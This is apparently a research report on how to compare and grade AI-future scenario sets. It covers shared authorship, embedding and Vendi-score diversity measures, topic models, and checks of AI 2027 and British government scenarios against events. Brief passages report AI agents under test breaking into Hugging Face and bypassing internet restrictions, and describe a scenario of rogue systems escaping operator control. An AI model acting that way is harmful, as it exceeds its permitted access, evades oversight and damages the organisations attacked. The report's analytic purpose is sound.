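| Absent pair | What the authors' material offers | Provisional type |
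|---|---|---|
| High displacement, low adoption | The office links displacement to widespread adoption | Close to impossible within one country |
| High capability, low adoption | The office accepts that it is possible but assumes that capability drives adoption | Known and left out |
| Low capability, high displacement | The office expects limited capability to keep displacement within certain roles and sectors | Judged unlikely |
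| High capability, high security | CFG's "Take-off" has an ending called "The Cognitive Revolution" as the alternative to "Loss of Control" | Possibly filled by a scenario outside the eleven |
| Low security, low displacement | Two scenarios with low security do not state displacement | Unclear until the authors fill in the blanks |

None of the five gaps is clearly an oversight. Either "Decentralised mayhem" or "Algorithms in the shadows" might fill the gap for low security with low displacement if it specified what happens to jobs. Coding CFG's other eight endings may fill the gap for high capability with high security. Reporting all 26 absent pairs as neglected futures would therefore overstate the findings.

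The high-capability, low-adoption gap is the most useful of the five because it affects decisions. Legal barriers, high prices or public distrust could keep powerful AI out of hospitals and schools. A finance ministry expecting tax revenue from an AI boom would want to know what happens if the technology arrives without one.

### Shared reviewers, sources and assumptions

The four collections are not fully independent, because the four organisations that produced them consult some of the same people. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, and Hamish Hobbs advised both CFG and the Government Office for Science. CFG's expert group also included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*. CFG staff also met regularly with other scenario writers in an informal study group, where they criticised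 one another's work.

The sources overlap too. CFG used projections from *AI 2027* as an upper limit on the computing power available for training, and took early ideas for parameters from a 2021 story by Kokotajlo. Both CFG and the office rely on data from the research group Epoch AI, tests by the AI evaluator METR, and the *International AI Safety Report*. The office's 2023 scenarios appeared while CFG's project was under way, and CFG took them as support for its choice of method.

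It is reasonable for teams to consult the same specialists, because few people specialize in AI forecasting and a team that ignored them would probably write worse scenarios. But if two groups omit the same future after consulting the same reviewer, their agreement is weaker evidence that the future is implausible than if they had worked separately. The number of scenarios therefore overstates the number of separate judgments behind them, as it does in the IPCC's database, where some models dominate.

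Statisticians have a formula for how much information correlated measurements provide. If n measurements all have the same correlation r with one another, averaging them is as informative as averaging this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Four collections with a correlation of 0.5 have an effective number of 1.6. This figure is only a rough guide, because nobody has measured the correlation between these collections and scenarios are not repeated measurements of one quantity. Still, it shows how quickly shared influences can reduce the value of adding another collection.

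Shared assumptions may matter more than shared names. CFG dropped rapid AI uptake and job losses from its core parameters because it saw both as largely consequences of other factors, such as capability and autonomy. The office kept both as separate uncertainties but generally tied adoption to capability. The appliedAI Institute treats adoption as a consequence of the speed of progress. All three choices make a future with powerful but little-used AI less likely to appear, so it would be a mistake to count its absence from the three collections as three separate judgments against it.

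Coders can test this dependence by leaving out one organisation's scenarios at a time. The eleven futures contain 28 pairs. That number falls to 27 without the Canadian scenarios, 26 without the CFG endings and ten without the office's scenarios. The illustration therefore mostly describes one government's set. Coders can also record every scenario's authors, reviewers and main sources, then count the pairs that appear in at least two collections with none of these in common.

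Scenarios from people outside this network might add more than another set from within it. Non-experts alone wrote the scenarios in 20 percent of the papers that Barnett and colleagues reviewed, and wrote them jointly with experts in another 27 percent. These writers included young Black adults in the United States and indigenous communities in Namibia and Angola. Many of their scenarios concern a single technology or community, so coders would enter "not stated" for many of the variables. The writers could be more useful as a second group for a hold-out test, choosing variables that the specialists' scenarios would then have to cover.

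## Comparing scenario texts with embeddings and topic models

Coding scenarios by hand takes two readers, shared definitions and a decision about every variable the text doesn't state. Software can compare the same texts in minutes. Text embeddings turn each passage into a list of numbers, so an analyst can calculate distances between texts. Topic models find themes in a collection and estimate how much of each text belongs to each theme. Both can handle more text than a person could read, but neither directly measures whether two scenarios end differently.

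### From passages to distances

A text embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a language model assigns to a passage so that passages similar in meaning lie close together. The analyst first splits the scenarios into comparable passages, such as the paragraphs about jobs in each, because whole documents mix many subjects and each model accepts only a limited length of text. *Using Text Embeddings for Deductive Qualitative Research at Scale in Physics Education* (2024) describes choosing a model that accepts up to 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words) so that the researchers could embed entire articles.

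Once the model has embedded the passages, the analyst compares each pair:

cosine similarity = Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ / ( √(Σᵢ aᵢ²) × √(Σᵢ bᵢ²) )

cosine distance = 1 − cosine similarity

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers in position i of the two lists. Passages with the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, and a distance of 0.04. Doubling every number in one list doesn't change the similarity or the distance, because both depend only on the direction of each list.

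The last step is to summarise the distances. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) does this for 160 scenarios that a language model wrote for testing how AI agents handle private information. The scenarios describe test situations rather than futures, but the calculation is the same. The average similarity is 0.42 across all 12,720 pairs, 0.66 for pairs from the same sector and 0.39 for pairs from different sectors. The paper presents this difference as confirmation that the sectors reflect real themes. However, each embedded text included its sector label, and a shared label could by itself make two texts more similar. Anyone comparing published scenarios should therefore remove titles, labels and organisation names before embedding them.

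### The Vendi score

An average similarity doesn't tell a reader how many different stories a set contains. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, propose a measure that estimates this. The analyst puts the similarities between n texts into an n-by-n table, with 1 for each text's similarity to itself, and divides every entry by n. The table's eigenvalues, λ, measure how much of the collection lies along each of n independent directions. They add up to 1, so the analyst can treat them as shares and calculate their entropy, which is highest when the shares are equal:

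Vendi score = exp( −Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ )

The score is n if no two texts have anything in common and 1 if all of them are identical. Suppose a set has three texts, two of them identical and the third with a similarity of zero to both. The eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the zero adds nothing to the sum:

Vendi score = exp( −⅔ ln ⅔ − ⅓ ln ⅓ ) = exp(0.637) ≈ 1.89

The set has three documents but only two stories, and the score is slightly below 2 because one story appears twice as often as the other.

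The Vendi score can also distinguish sets that have the same average distance, such as the earlier set with a scenario at each corner of a square and the set with two duplicated pairs at opposite corners. If similarity is 1 when two scenarios match on both variables, 0.5 when they match on one and 0 when they match on neither, the four corners score 2.83 and the duplicated pairs score 2. Friedman and Dieng found a similar case in chemistry, where one program for generating molecules ranked among the most diverse by average dissimilarity but was the least diverse by Vendi score, because it produced clusters of nearly identical molecules.

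The score depends heavily on the embedding model's similarities. Five scenarios with a pairwise similarity of 0.39 score 3.9, and five with a pairwise similarity of 0.66 score 2.6. Two models might produce these different scores for the same five texts, so an analyst should compare only scores from the same model. The highest possible score is the number of texts, which favours larger sets. Friedman and Dieng warn that random noise can score highly, so five incoherent stories might outscore five careful ones.

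### How well diversity measures rank collections

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) catalogued 21 such measures in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* and tested whether they rank collections correctly. They separate diversity into variety (the number of categories), balance (how evenly the items are spread across them) and disparity (how different the categories are). For each property, they built sequences of five collections in which only that property changed. One sequence went from 10 topics to 50. Each collection had 10,000 items, either simulated points or sentences from Wikipedia.

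A measure that always ranked the five collections correctly would have a rank correlation of 1. On the Wikipedia sentences, Graph Entropy, which treats the texts as a network, did best with an average of 0.88, and the Vendi score reached 0.77. Mean pairwise distance, the most common measure, did about half as well on sentences as on simulated points, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. No measure responded to only one of the three properties, so one cannot tell from a higher score whether a scenario set has more themes or just covers its themes more evenly.

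The embedding model also affected the results. Mean pairwise distance detected balance poorly with one model and well with another. The benchmark included no texts as long as a scenario, and a ranking based on 10,000 sentences may not hold for a set of five documents. For small sets, the Vendi score has the advantage of being interpretable. By contrast, *emb-diversity* (2026), which presents a software package for these measures, reports Graph Entropy values of 5,539.1 and 5,538.9 for two collections of essays, figures that mean little on their own.

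### Topics and topic shares

Older topic models use word counts. The best-known, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. A topic about work might give high probabilities to "jobs", "wages" and "skills". The program looks for topics and mixtures that account well for the words in the documents, and the analyst then names each topic after reading its most probable words. LDA ignores word order, so it treats "Governments control AI companies" and "AI companies control governments" as identical.

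Newer topic models start from embeddings. *Mapping of Subjective Accounts into Interpreted Clusters (MOSAIC)* (2025) describes how one of them, BERTopic, embeds the passages, reduces the embeddings to fewer dimensions, finds dense clusters and picks out the words that distinguish each cluster. Each topic is a cluster of passages, and a topic's share of a scenario is the fraction of the scenario's passages in that cluster. The clustering step can leave isolated passages without a topic, which is a drawback for anyone looking for unusual futures.

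To compare two scenarios, the analyst can add up the differences between their topic shares and halve the total:

difference = ½ × Σₖ | share of topic k in A − share of topic k in B |

The measured difference between two scenarios depends on the number of topics in the model. Suppose a model with two topics assigns 60 percent of each scenario's text to work and 40 percent to security, so the difference is zero. A model with three topics might split work into job losses and retraining. If one scenario discusses only job losses and the other only retraining, the difference becomes 60 percent. The analyst should therefore repeat the comparison with several numbers of topics and report which differences remain.

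### A topic model of 16 foresight reports

*Sensemaking and lens-shaping* (Rosa, Gudowsky and Repo, 2021) used LDA to compare 16 reports about the future. One came from CIMULACT, a European project that asked citizens what future they wanted, and experts wrote the other 15. The researchers tried 12, 15, 20, 30 and 50 topics and got consistent results. They chose 20 because these topics covered the variety in the reports and were still distinct enough to explain.

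| Topic | Share of citizen report | Average share of expert reports |
|---|---|---|
| Food and energy systems transformation | 47.7% | 8.3% |
| Public services using data | 27.6% | 10.0% |
| Multi-level EU development | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Global economic change | 2.6% | 12.6% |
| Developing new materials | 0.7% | 7.7% |
| National economic growth | 0.2% | 2.2% |

Rosa and colleagues conclude that citizens care more about daily life and public benefits, and experts more about economic growth and technology. An earlier comparison, in which people read the reports, reached similar conclusions. The reading took nearly eight person-months, and the topic model less than one. But the researchers already knew the reports well, which helped them interpret the topics, so a team new to the texts might not save as much time.

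Some of the differences in the table are less clear than they look. The average of 1.4 percent for EU development leaves out one report that devoted 62.2 percent to the topic. Including it raises the average to about 5.5 percent, close to the citizens' 6.2. The label "Food and energy systems transformation" is also narrower than the topic it describes. The topic's 20 key words include "food", "energy" and "sustainable", but also "development", "education", "models", "order", "make" and "part". A high share for this topic could therefore partly reflect a general way of writing about social change.

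The citizen report covered 15 of the 20 topics. The five missing topics included "Energy production and distribution technologies", which appeared in ten of the 16 reports. The citizens may still have discussed energy, since "energy" is a key word of the topic that takes up almost half of their report. The missing topic combines energy with words such as "gas", "shale", "robots" and "printing". A missing topic therefore means that a text lacks a particular mix of words, and someone has to read the text to find out whether it also lacks the subject.

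Topic models can also supply material for new scenarios. Fergnani and Jackson (2019), in *Extracting scenario archetypes*, start from a method that uses four fixed types of future: continued growth, collapse, discipline and transformation. They propose extracting the types from documents about the future instead. The types then depend less on one theorist's choice and more on which documents the analyst collects.

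### Sameness in text written by language models

*Polyscene* cites recent studies that use language models to draft foresight scenarios. Organisations that draft with similar models may produce similar scenarios even if they never consult each other. Research on other kinds of writing suggests that the similarity could be greater in style than in subject matter.

*emb-diversity* compares about 800 essays by people with a similar number by language models on the same prompts. The machine-written essays have a Vendi score 6 percent lower than the human ones with an embedding model for meaning (83.8 against 89.0), and about half as high with one for style (1.57 against 3.3). The shared prompts limit how much either group could vary in subject, so the small gap in meaning may not apply to scenarios, whose authors choose what happens.

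Editing with a language model can also make texts more alike. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) finds that people's revisions moved their essays by small amounts in varied directions, while revisions by language models moved them farther and in a common direction. Essays written by the models clustered tightly in a region with no human essays. A team that drafts its own scenarios and then has a model expand them could therefore lose some of the differences between the scenarios.

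*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) compares metaphors written by people with those written by models playing a range of personas. It measures how similar each metaphor is to the average of the others written for the same situation, so differences in subject don't count as diversity. To make the simulated writers more varied, the researchers had some personas write in another language and translate the result into English.

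Not every study finds that machine-written text is less diverse. In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), human answers had the most even use of vocabulary in two tasks, but one version of Google's Gemini 2.5 used vocabulary more evenly than people in a third. Three other models produced less diverse answers than Gemini. In *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, Kendro and Maloney (2025) compared four ChatGPT models with 240 people on six aspects of vocabulary and found differences on all six. ChatGPT-4.5 had a more diverse vocabulary than older models but was less like the human writers. A varied vocabulary is weak evidence of varied futures, because a model can describe the same plot in different words.

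### When distance measures the wrong thing

Embedding distance may reflect how a scenario is written rather than what happens in it, and this is the main threat to validity. Policy Horizons Canada tells parts of its scenarios through comics and letters, while the Government Office for Science writes reports. The same future told in both forms could be counted as two different futures. Differences in length, country names and technical terms can have the same effect. The word "scenario" is also ambiguous. Barnett and colleagues rejected 436 abstracts in their review, and 183 of these mentioned scenarios but were not about imagining futures. Many of the 183 were about test conditions, such as those a self-driving car might meet.

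The opposite error occurs when different futures look alike because the texts share a structure. *The Algebra of Narratives and the Monitoring of Their Relative Dominance* (2026) examines two collections of twelve narratives each and finds that structural similarities mask the differences between them. For example, two texts represented by the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of zero. If shared background material adds 2 to every number, the vectors become (3, 2) and (2, 3), and their similarity rises to 0.92. Scenarios in one published set often share a lot of background, such as the country, starting year and list of technologies.

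The paper defines "pure narratives" as what remains of each text after removing the part common to the collection. An analyst can approximate this by subtracting the average embedding of a large group of similar texts from each text's embedding. Subtracting the average of only the two texts being compared would not work, because it would make the embeddings of any two different texts exact opposites.

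Scenarios with opposite outcomes are harder to tell apart. In one scenario, a treaty might hold and governments keep control of AI, while in another the treaty fails and governments lose control. The two texts use almost all the same words and cover the same topics. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) shows that, for embeddings covered by its theory, two documents are close when they have a similar mixture of topics. These two scenarios would therefore be close even if the embedding worked as intended. The theory does not yet cover transformer models, which most analysts now use, so analysts need to test how these models treat reversed outcomes.

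*Polyscene* avoids the problem by comparing the final values of the analyst's variables in each scenario, regardless of how the scenario is worded. This requires a formal model of the subject, which published AI scenarios do not have.

### Testing a measure before using it

To measure how much distance comes from wording alone, an analyst can ask several people to rewrite one scenario without changing its events, then measure the distances between the versions. If those distances average 0.10, a distance of 0.08 between two published scenarios is no evidence that they describe different futures. Changing the genre, the length, or the names of countries and companies shows which of these features contributes most to the distance. Using a single language model for the rewriting would be a mistake, because its style could make the versions too similar.

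In a harder test, the analyst writes two new versions of each of 20 scenarios: a paraphrase that keeps the outcome, and a version that reverses the outcome with as few edits as possible. The measure passes on a scenario if it places the reversed version farther from the original than the paraphrase. Random guessing would pass on about ten scenarios on average, and on 15 or more only 2 percent of the time. If the measure passed on almost none, its distances would be following wording so closely that the analyst should not use them to compare outcomes.

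The analyst should also check the distances against human coding. Eleven coded futures form 55 pairs, and a rank correlation shows whether pairs that differ more in their codes also tend to be farther apart as texts. The 55 distances come from only 11 texts, so they provide much less evidence than 55 independent observations would.

*Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* (2026) measures how well a model's clusters match those made by people, and how well pairs of people match each other. Agreement between people is a useful reference point because, if two people agree only moderately, it would be unreasonable to expect a model to agree closely with either. The study also ranked embedding models by how well they matched people's associations. This ranking had a correlation of only 0.62 with the models' ranking on the Danish part of a standard benchmark, so the top model on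 a public leaderboard may not be the best one for scenarios.

### Why finding a missing future takes an outside list

Even a measure that passes these tests can only describe the texts it is given. It can find near-duplicates, such as two organisations' versions of the same story, and group passages by theme so that human coders know where to look. It cannot identify missing futures from the gaps between texts, because a few scenarios leave almost all of an embedding space with 384 dimensions empty, as they would with any long list of variables, and an empty point has no text to explain what it would mean.

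Rosa and colleagues could find topics missing from the citizen report only because the 15 expert reports covered them. A subject that all 16 reports ignored could not have become a topic. The reports date mostly from the mid-2010s, and pandemics appear in none of the 20 keyword lists. Some of the reports may still have discussed pandemics briefly. The researchers acknowledge that their method tends to erase niche subjects, so readers cannot tell from the model's output whether nobody raised a subject or a few authors mentioned it in passing.

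Sorting texts into categories chosen in advance shows which topics they barely cover. Barbosa, Lyra and colleagues (2024), in *Hindsight to foresight*, used software to search 203 articles in a futures journal for dated statements about the future. After removing errors and duplicates by hand, they had 214 events, which they sorted into 14 such categories. Technology had 38 events and the environment 36, while law and health had four each. A topic model might never have produced a category for law from four statements. But the software looked for dated events, so it could have missed undated discussions of law or health.

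Embeddings can help apply such a list to a large collection. The physics education study represented each of ten topics by the average embedding of its 15 most typical articles, then compared other texts with these averages. An analyst of AI scenarios could collect 15 passages about recessions, average their embeddings and look for the closest passage in every scenario. If none is close, a person should read the scenarios to check whether any includes a recession. The search would still not show whether a scenario combines a recession with rapid AI progress, because the two themes could appear in separate passages about different years. Checking for that combination requires human coders, or software that has passed the same tests against them.

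## Checking AI scenario sets against events so far

Embeddings and topic models can only compare scenarios with other texts. Once part of the period a scenario covers has passed, analysts can also compare it with events, as reviewers did with Britain's energy scenarios. The range test is harder to apply to AI scenarios because most published ones describe 2030 or later, and few give numbers for earlier years.

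### Setting the rules before rereading

The analyst should list the developments to check, with a date and a source for each, before rereading the scenarios. Someone who starts with the scenarios will tend to remember the events that match them. Ideally, a person who has never read the scenarios draws up the list from a fixed source, such as each month's leading news stories about AI. Each event should be checked only against scenarios that were public before it happened.

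A coder then gives each scenario one of three marks for each event. The event is "stated" if the scenario describes something of the same kind, "contradicted" if the scenario cannot be true alongside it, and "compatible but unmentioned" otherwise. As in the range test, one scenario is enough for a hit, so a set states an event if any of its scenarios does. A set contradicts an event only if all of its scenarios do.

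The coder should record timing separately from whether an event happened. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reviews Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years to 2026. It predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. Both happened in late 2022. The scenario also predicted a rise in AI propaganda, which did not happen. These predictions count as two hits and a miss if dates are ignored, but as three misses if the year must be right.

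Checking scenarios against a list of events shows what they omit. To find what they wrongly assert, the coder also needs a list of the scenarios' own dated claims. Some of those claims will not be due yet. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, marks such claims as open or pending.

### How *AI 2027* did in 2025

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) is the most detailed look-back so far. It takes the claims in the group's own storyline, published in April 2025, and checks them against events in the rest of that year. It grades numerical claims and descriptions of events separately.

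For numerical predictions, it estimated a pace of progress, where 1 means that reality moved as fast as the story. In the story, a leading company's valuation reached $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication, a pace of about a third.

| Prediction for 2025 | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
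| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Overall, the quantitative measures progressed at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of the described events were on schedule. In the story, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. That year starts 21 months after publication. At 65 percent of the pace, those 21 months become 32, which moves the start of the transition to late 2027. The same calculation moves the end to mid-2029. The group's model, after allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff, put the transition from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

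The 65 percent figure, like the IPCC's medians, depends on weighting. The graders averaged within categories first, which is sensible because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Counting each prediction equally instead gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent.

The grade also depends on which version of a prediction the graders use. The length of coding tasks that AI systems complete 80 percent of the time grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the group's April 2025 model. It grew at 0.66 times the pace of the path on the graph the group originally published, which contained an error. Graders should therefore save the exact text and figures they intend to test.

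Revised estimates of the past also complicate grading. The graders found that AI was speeding up AI research less than predicted, but they had also lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. Suppose a scenario put the speed-up at 20 percent at the start of a year and 40 percent at the end. If the true figures were 5 and 20 percent, the speed-up grew by 15 points, but measured from the original estimate it did not grow at all. AI Futures Project explained in a reply to a reader that it made its original estimate before a trial by the AI evaluator METR found that AI tools slowed programmers down.

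The grades for described events are more subjective, because the authors graded their own work and had no scoring rule for words such as "frequently". They acknowledge that one long passage on how companies train models to follow written principles was already true when they published it. They also name the episode in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" as a possible counterexample to their prediction that chatbots would cause no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on the forum LessWrong objected that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong.

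### What a storyline's pace can tell a planner

A single storyline has no range, so even a good one will get most details wrong. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the group wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail, and that vaguer statements are more likely to be true. A story with many claims, like a long list of ranges, will rarely be right about all of them, so scoring the whole story as right or wrong would penalise its authors for being specific.

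Whether a pace of 65 percent is a failure depends on what the authors meant the story to represent. Lifland says its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Scott Alexander, another co-author, suggested in Astral Codex Ten that readers treat it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which would mean the authors expected events to move more slowly about four times in five.

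The pace has also changed since February. One of the graders wrote in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue had moved further ahead of the story and valuations had roughly caught up. AI Futures Project's timelines lengthened during 2025, then shortened slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026). In November, the group titled its next update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". A planner who had adjusted a strategy to the 65 percent figure would have needed to reconsider it within the year.

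### An earlier British set with several dates

The Government Office for Science has also looked back at its earlier scenarios, but it explained what it changed without testing them. Its 2026 edition describes events since the office developed the first set in 2023. Capital spending by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system that had cost far less to train than Western ones. American policy also shifted from safety towards growth.

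An annex compares the two sets. The office lowered the capability score of "AI Wild West", now "Open Frontier", from 3 to 1 so that the scenario represents a slowdown. It lowered the safety score of "AI on a Knife Edge", now "Take-Off", from 4 to 1, mainly to reflect the scenario's themes and incorporate those of another scenario. Both changes were design choices, and because the scores are relative, a lower capability score does not mean that the office now expects weaker AI.

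Testing the earlier set, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), against events requires a publication date, but the 2026 edition gives three: April 2024 in the table of contents, April 2025 in the foreword and the annex heading, and January 2024 in the annex table. January 2024 is also the date on the earlier edition's cover. The simplest explanation is that the office finished the text by January 2024 and released it in April 2025, and that April 2024 is a mistake.

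Whether a scenario counts as a successful forecast can depend on the date assigned to the scenario set. *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* summarises "AI Wild West" as a world in which many different actors, including authoritarian states, own and run moderately capable systems. A coder might count DeepSeek's release as an event of that kind. The match is a hit if the set is dated January 2024, a year before the release, but not if it is dated April 2025, when DeepSeek was already widely known. The public date is safer because outsiders cannot check whether the text changed between the two dates. However, a coder could claim an earlier date for any passage that also appears in a 2023 Government Office for Science paper, which contained scenarios to 2030 and was based on research from April to September of that year.

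### Four developments of 2026

The next test starts from events. It covers four developments:

- **Task length.** METR measures how long skilled people need for the software tasks that AI systems complete about half the time. The Government Office for Science reports a rise from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has since added a model at 16 hours or more.
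- **Hugging Face.** In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's later investigation found that about 700 agents took part.
- **Pauses.** OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it paused training of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).
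- **White House accord.** On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press covered in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

The table compares these with the five new scenarios that the Government Office for Science published on 15 June 2026, and with the two endings of "The Plateau". *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which CFG staff published in July 2025, includes that scenario. It is only one of CFG's five, so its column does not assess the whole set. One coder assigned the marks for this reference, already knowing the events, which breaks the first rule of the protocol.

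| Development | Government Office for Science, five scenarios | CFG's "The Plateau", two endings |
|---|---|---|
| Task length reaches 12 hours | Not eligible | Compatible but unmentioned |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Stated | Compatible but unmentioned |
| Developers pause training | Compatible but unmentioned | Compatible but unmentioned |
| Voluntary White House accord | Compatible but unmentioned | Compatible but unmentioned |

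The office's scenarios are not eligible on task length because the office already knew the figure and cited it. "The Plateau" is harder to classify. In that scenario, agents lose track during long workflows, which is hard to reconcile with 12-hour tasks, but AI excels at programming, the field METR measures. Another person classifying the scenario could reasonably choose "contradicted".

The scenario that matches the Hugging Face intrusion is "Open Frontier", in which AI systems become attackers after their operators lose control of them, and rogue systems coordinate vast numbers of copies. However, the scenario describes 2030 and a world of freely available models, while the real agents belonged to a company testing its own systems. The office also published the scenario less than a month before the intrusion, so the match deserves less credit than one made years ahead. Even a few weeks'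 difference in publication date matters. For example, 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) includes a note for viewers that its makers recorded it on 3 July, before the hack.

The pauses are the most informative omission, since no developer in these seven futures stops training because its systems are unsafe. The office lists inputs such as computing power, data and algorithms as possible constraints on AI progress. In its two slow scenarios, progress slows after 2028 because those inputs run short or conflict disrupts supply. In "The Plateau", companies run out of data and investors. One fictional company, OmniAI, withholds part of a product over fears of misuse, but only after training the model. A developer's decision to stop training for safety reasons therefore looks like a variable missing from the list.

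In both of the office's slow scenarios, investment cuts have also constrained safety research. But if the pauses lengthened, progress might slow while companies spent more on safety than before. The set has no scenario with that combination, so a department preparing for slow progress could not use the set to test its plans for it.

The accord may matter less. In "Augmented Growth", earlier incidents lead allied countries to agree on safety standards, a similar international response. The office excludes only new British government policy, so an American accord was within its scope.

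### Why no scenario has failed yet

None of the marks is "contradicted", but this is weak evidence that the scenarios are good. The office's slow scenarios allow rapid progress until 2028, so no advance in 2026 could have ruled them out. Vague scenarios about distant years pass this kind of test easily. Events could more easily contradict the claims in "The Plateau" that have specific dates, such as an investment drought by late 2026.

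There are also too few events to rank the sets. The office's scenarios state one of the three developments for which they are eligible, but even a set that stated half of all major developments would have a 50% chance of stating at most one of three. The three are not independent, because the Hugging Face intrusion prompted some of the later caution. All of them are on the list because they made headlines, and a list drawn up in January might have included developments that never happened.

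Several predictions in *AI 2027* fall due at the end of 2026, and some are much easier to check than others. One is that the leading company's annualised revenue will reach $55 billion. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's at over $40 billion in August. Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to an unnamed source in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). If that is right, revenue reached the predicted level early.

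The prediction about task length will be harder to check. In a central path from the group's April 2025 model, AI systems complete 80 percent of coding tasks that take people about three working weeks, or 120 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Unless METR adds much longer tasks, graders will be unable to distinguish a system that just misses the prediction from one that far exceeds it.

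In the story, AI also makes research on AI software 1.9 times as fast by the end of the year. The available evidence is mixed. METR's trial found that early-2025 tools slowed developers down, while the median answer in a survey of Anthropic's technical staff was that AI doubled their coding speed. AI Futures Project notes that even doubling coding speed would speed up research as a whole by much less, because experiments also need computing power. It expects the evidence at the end of 2026 to still leave considerable doubt about whether takeoff will begin in 2027.
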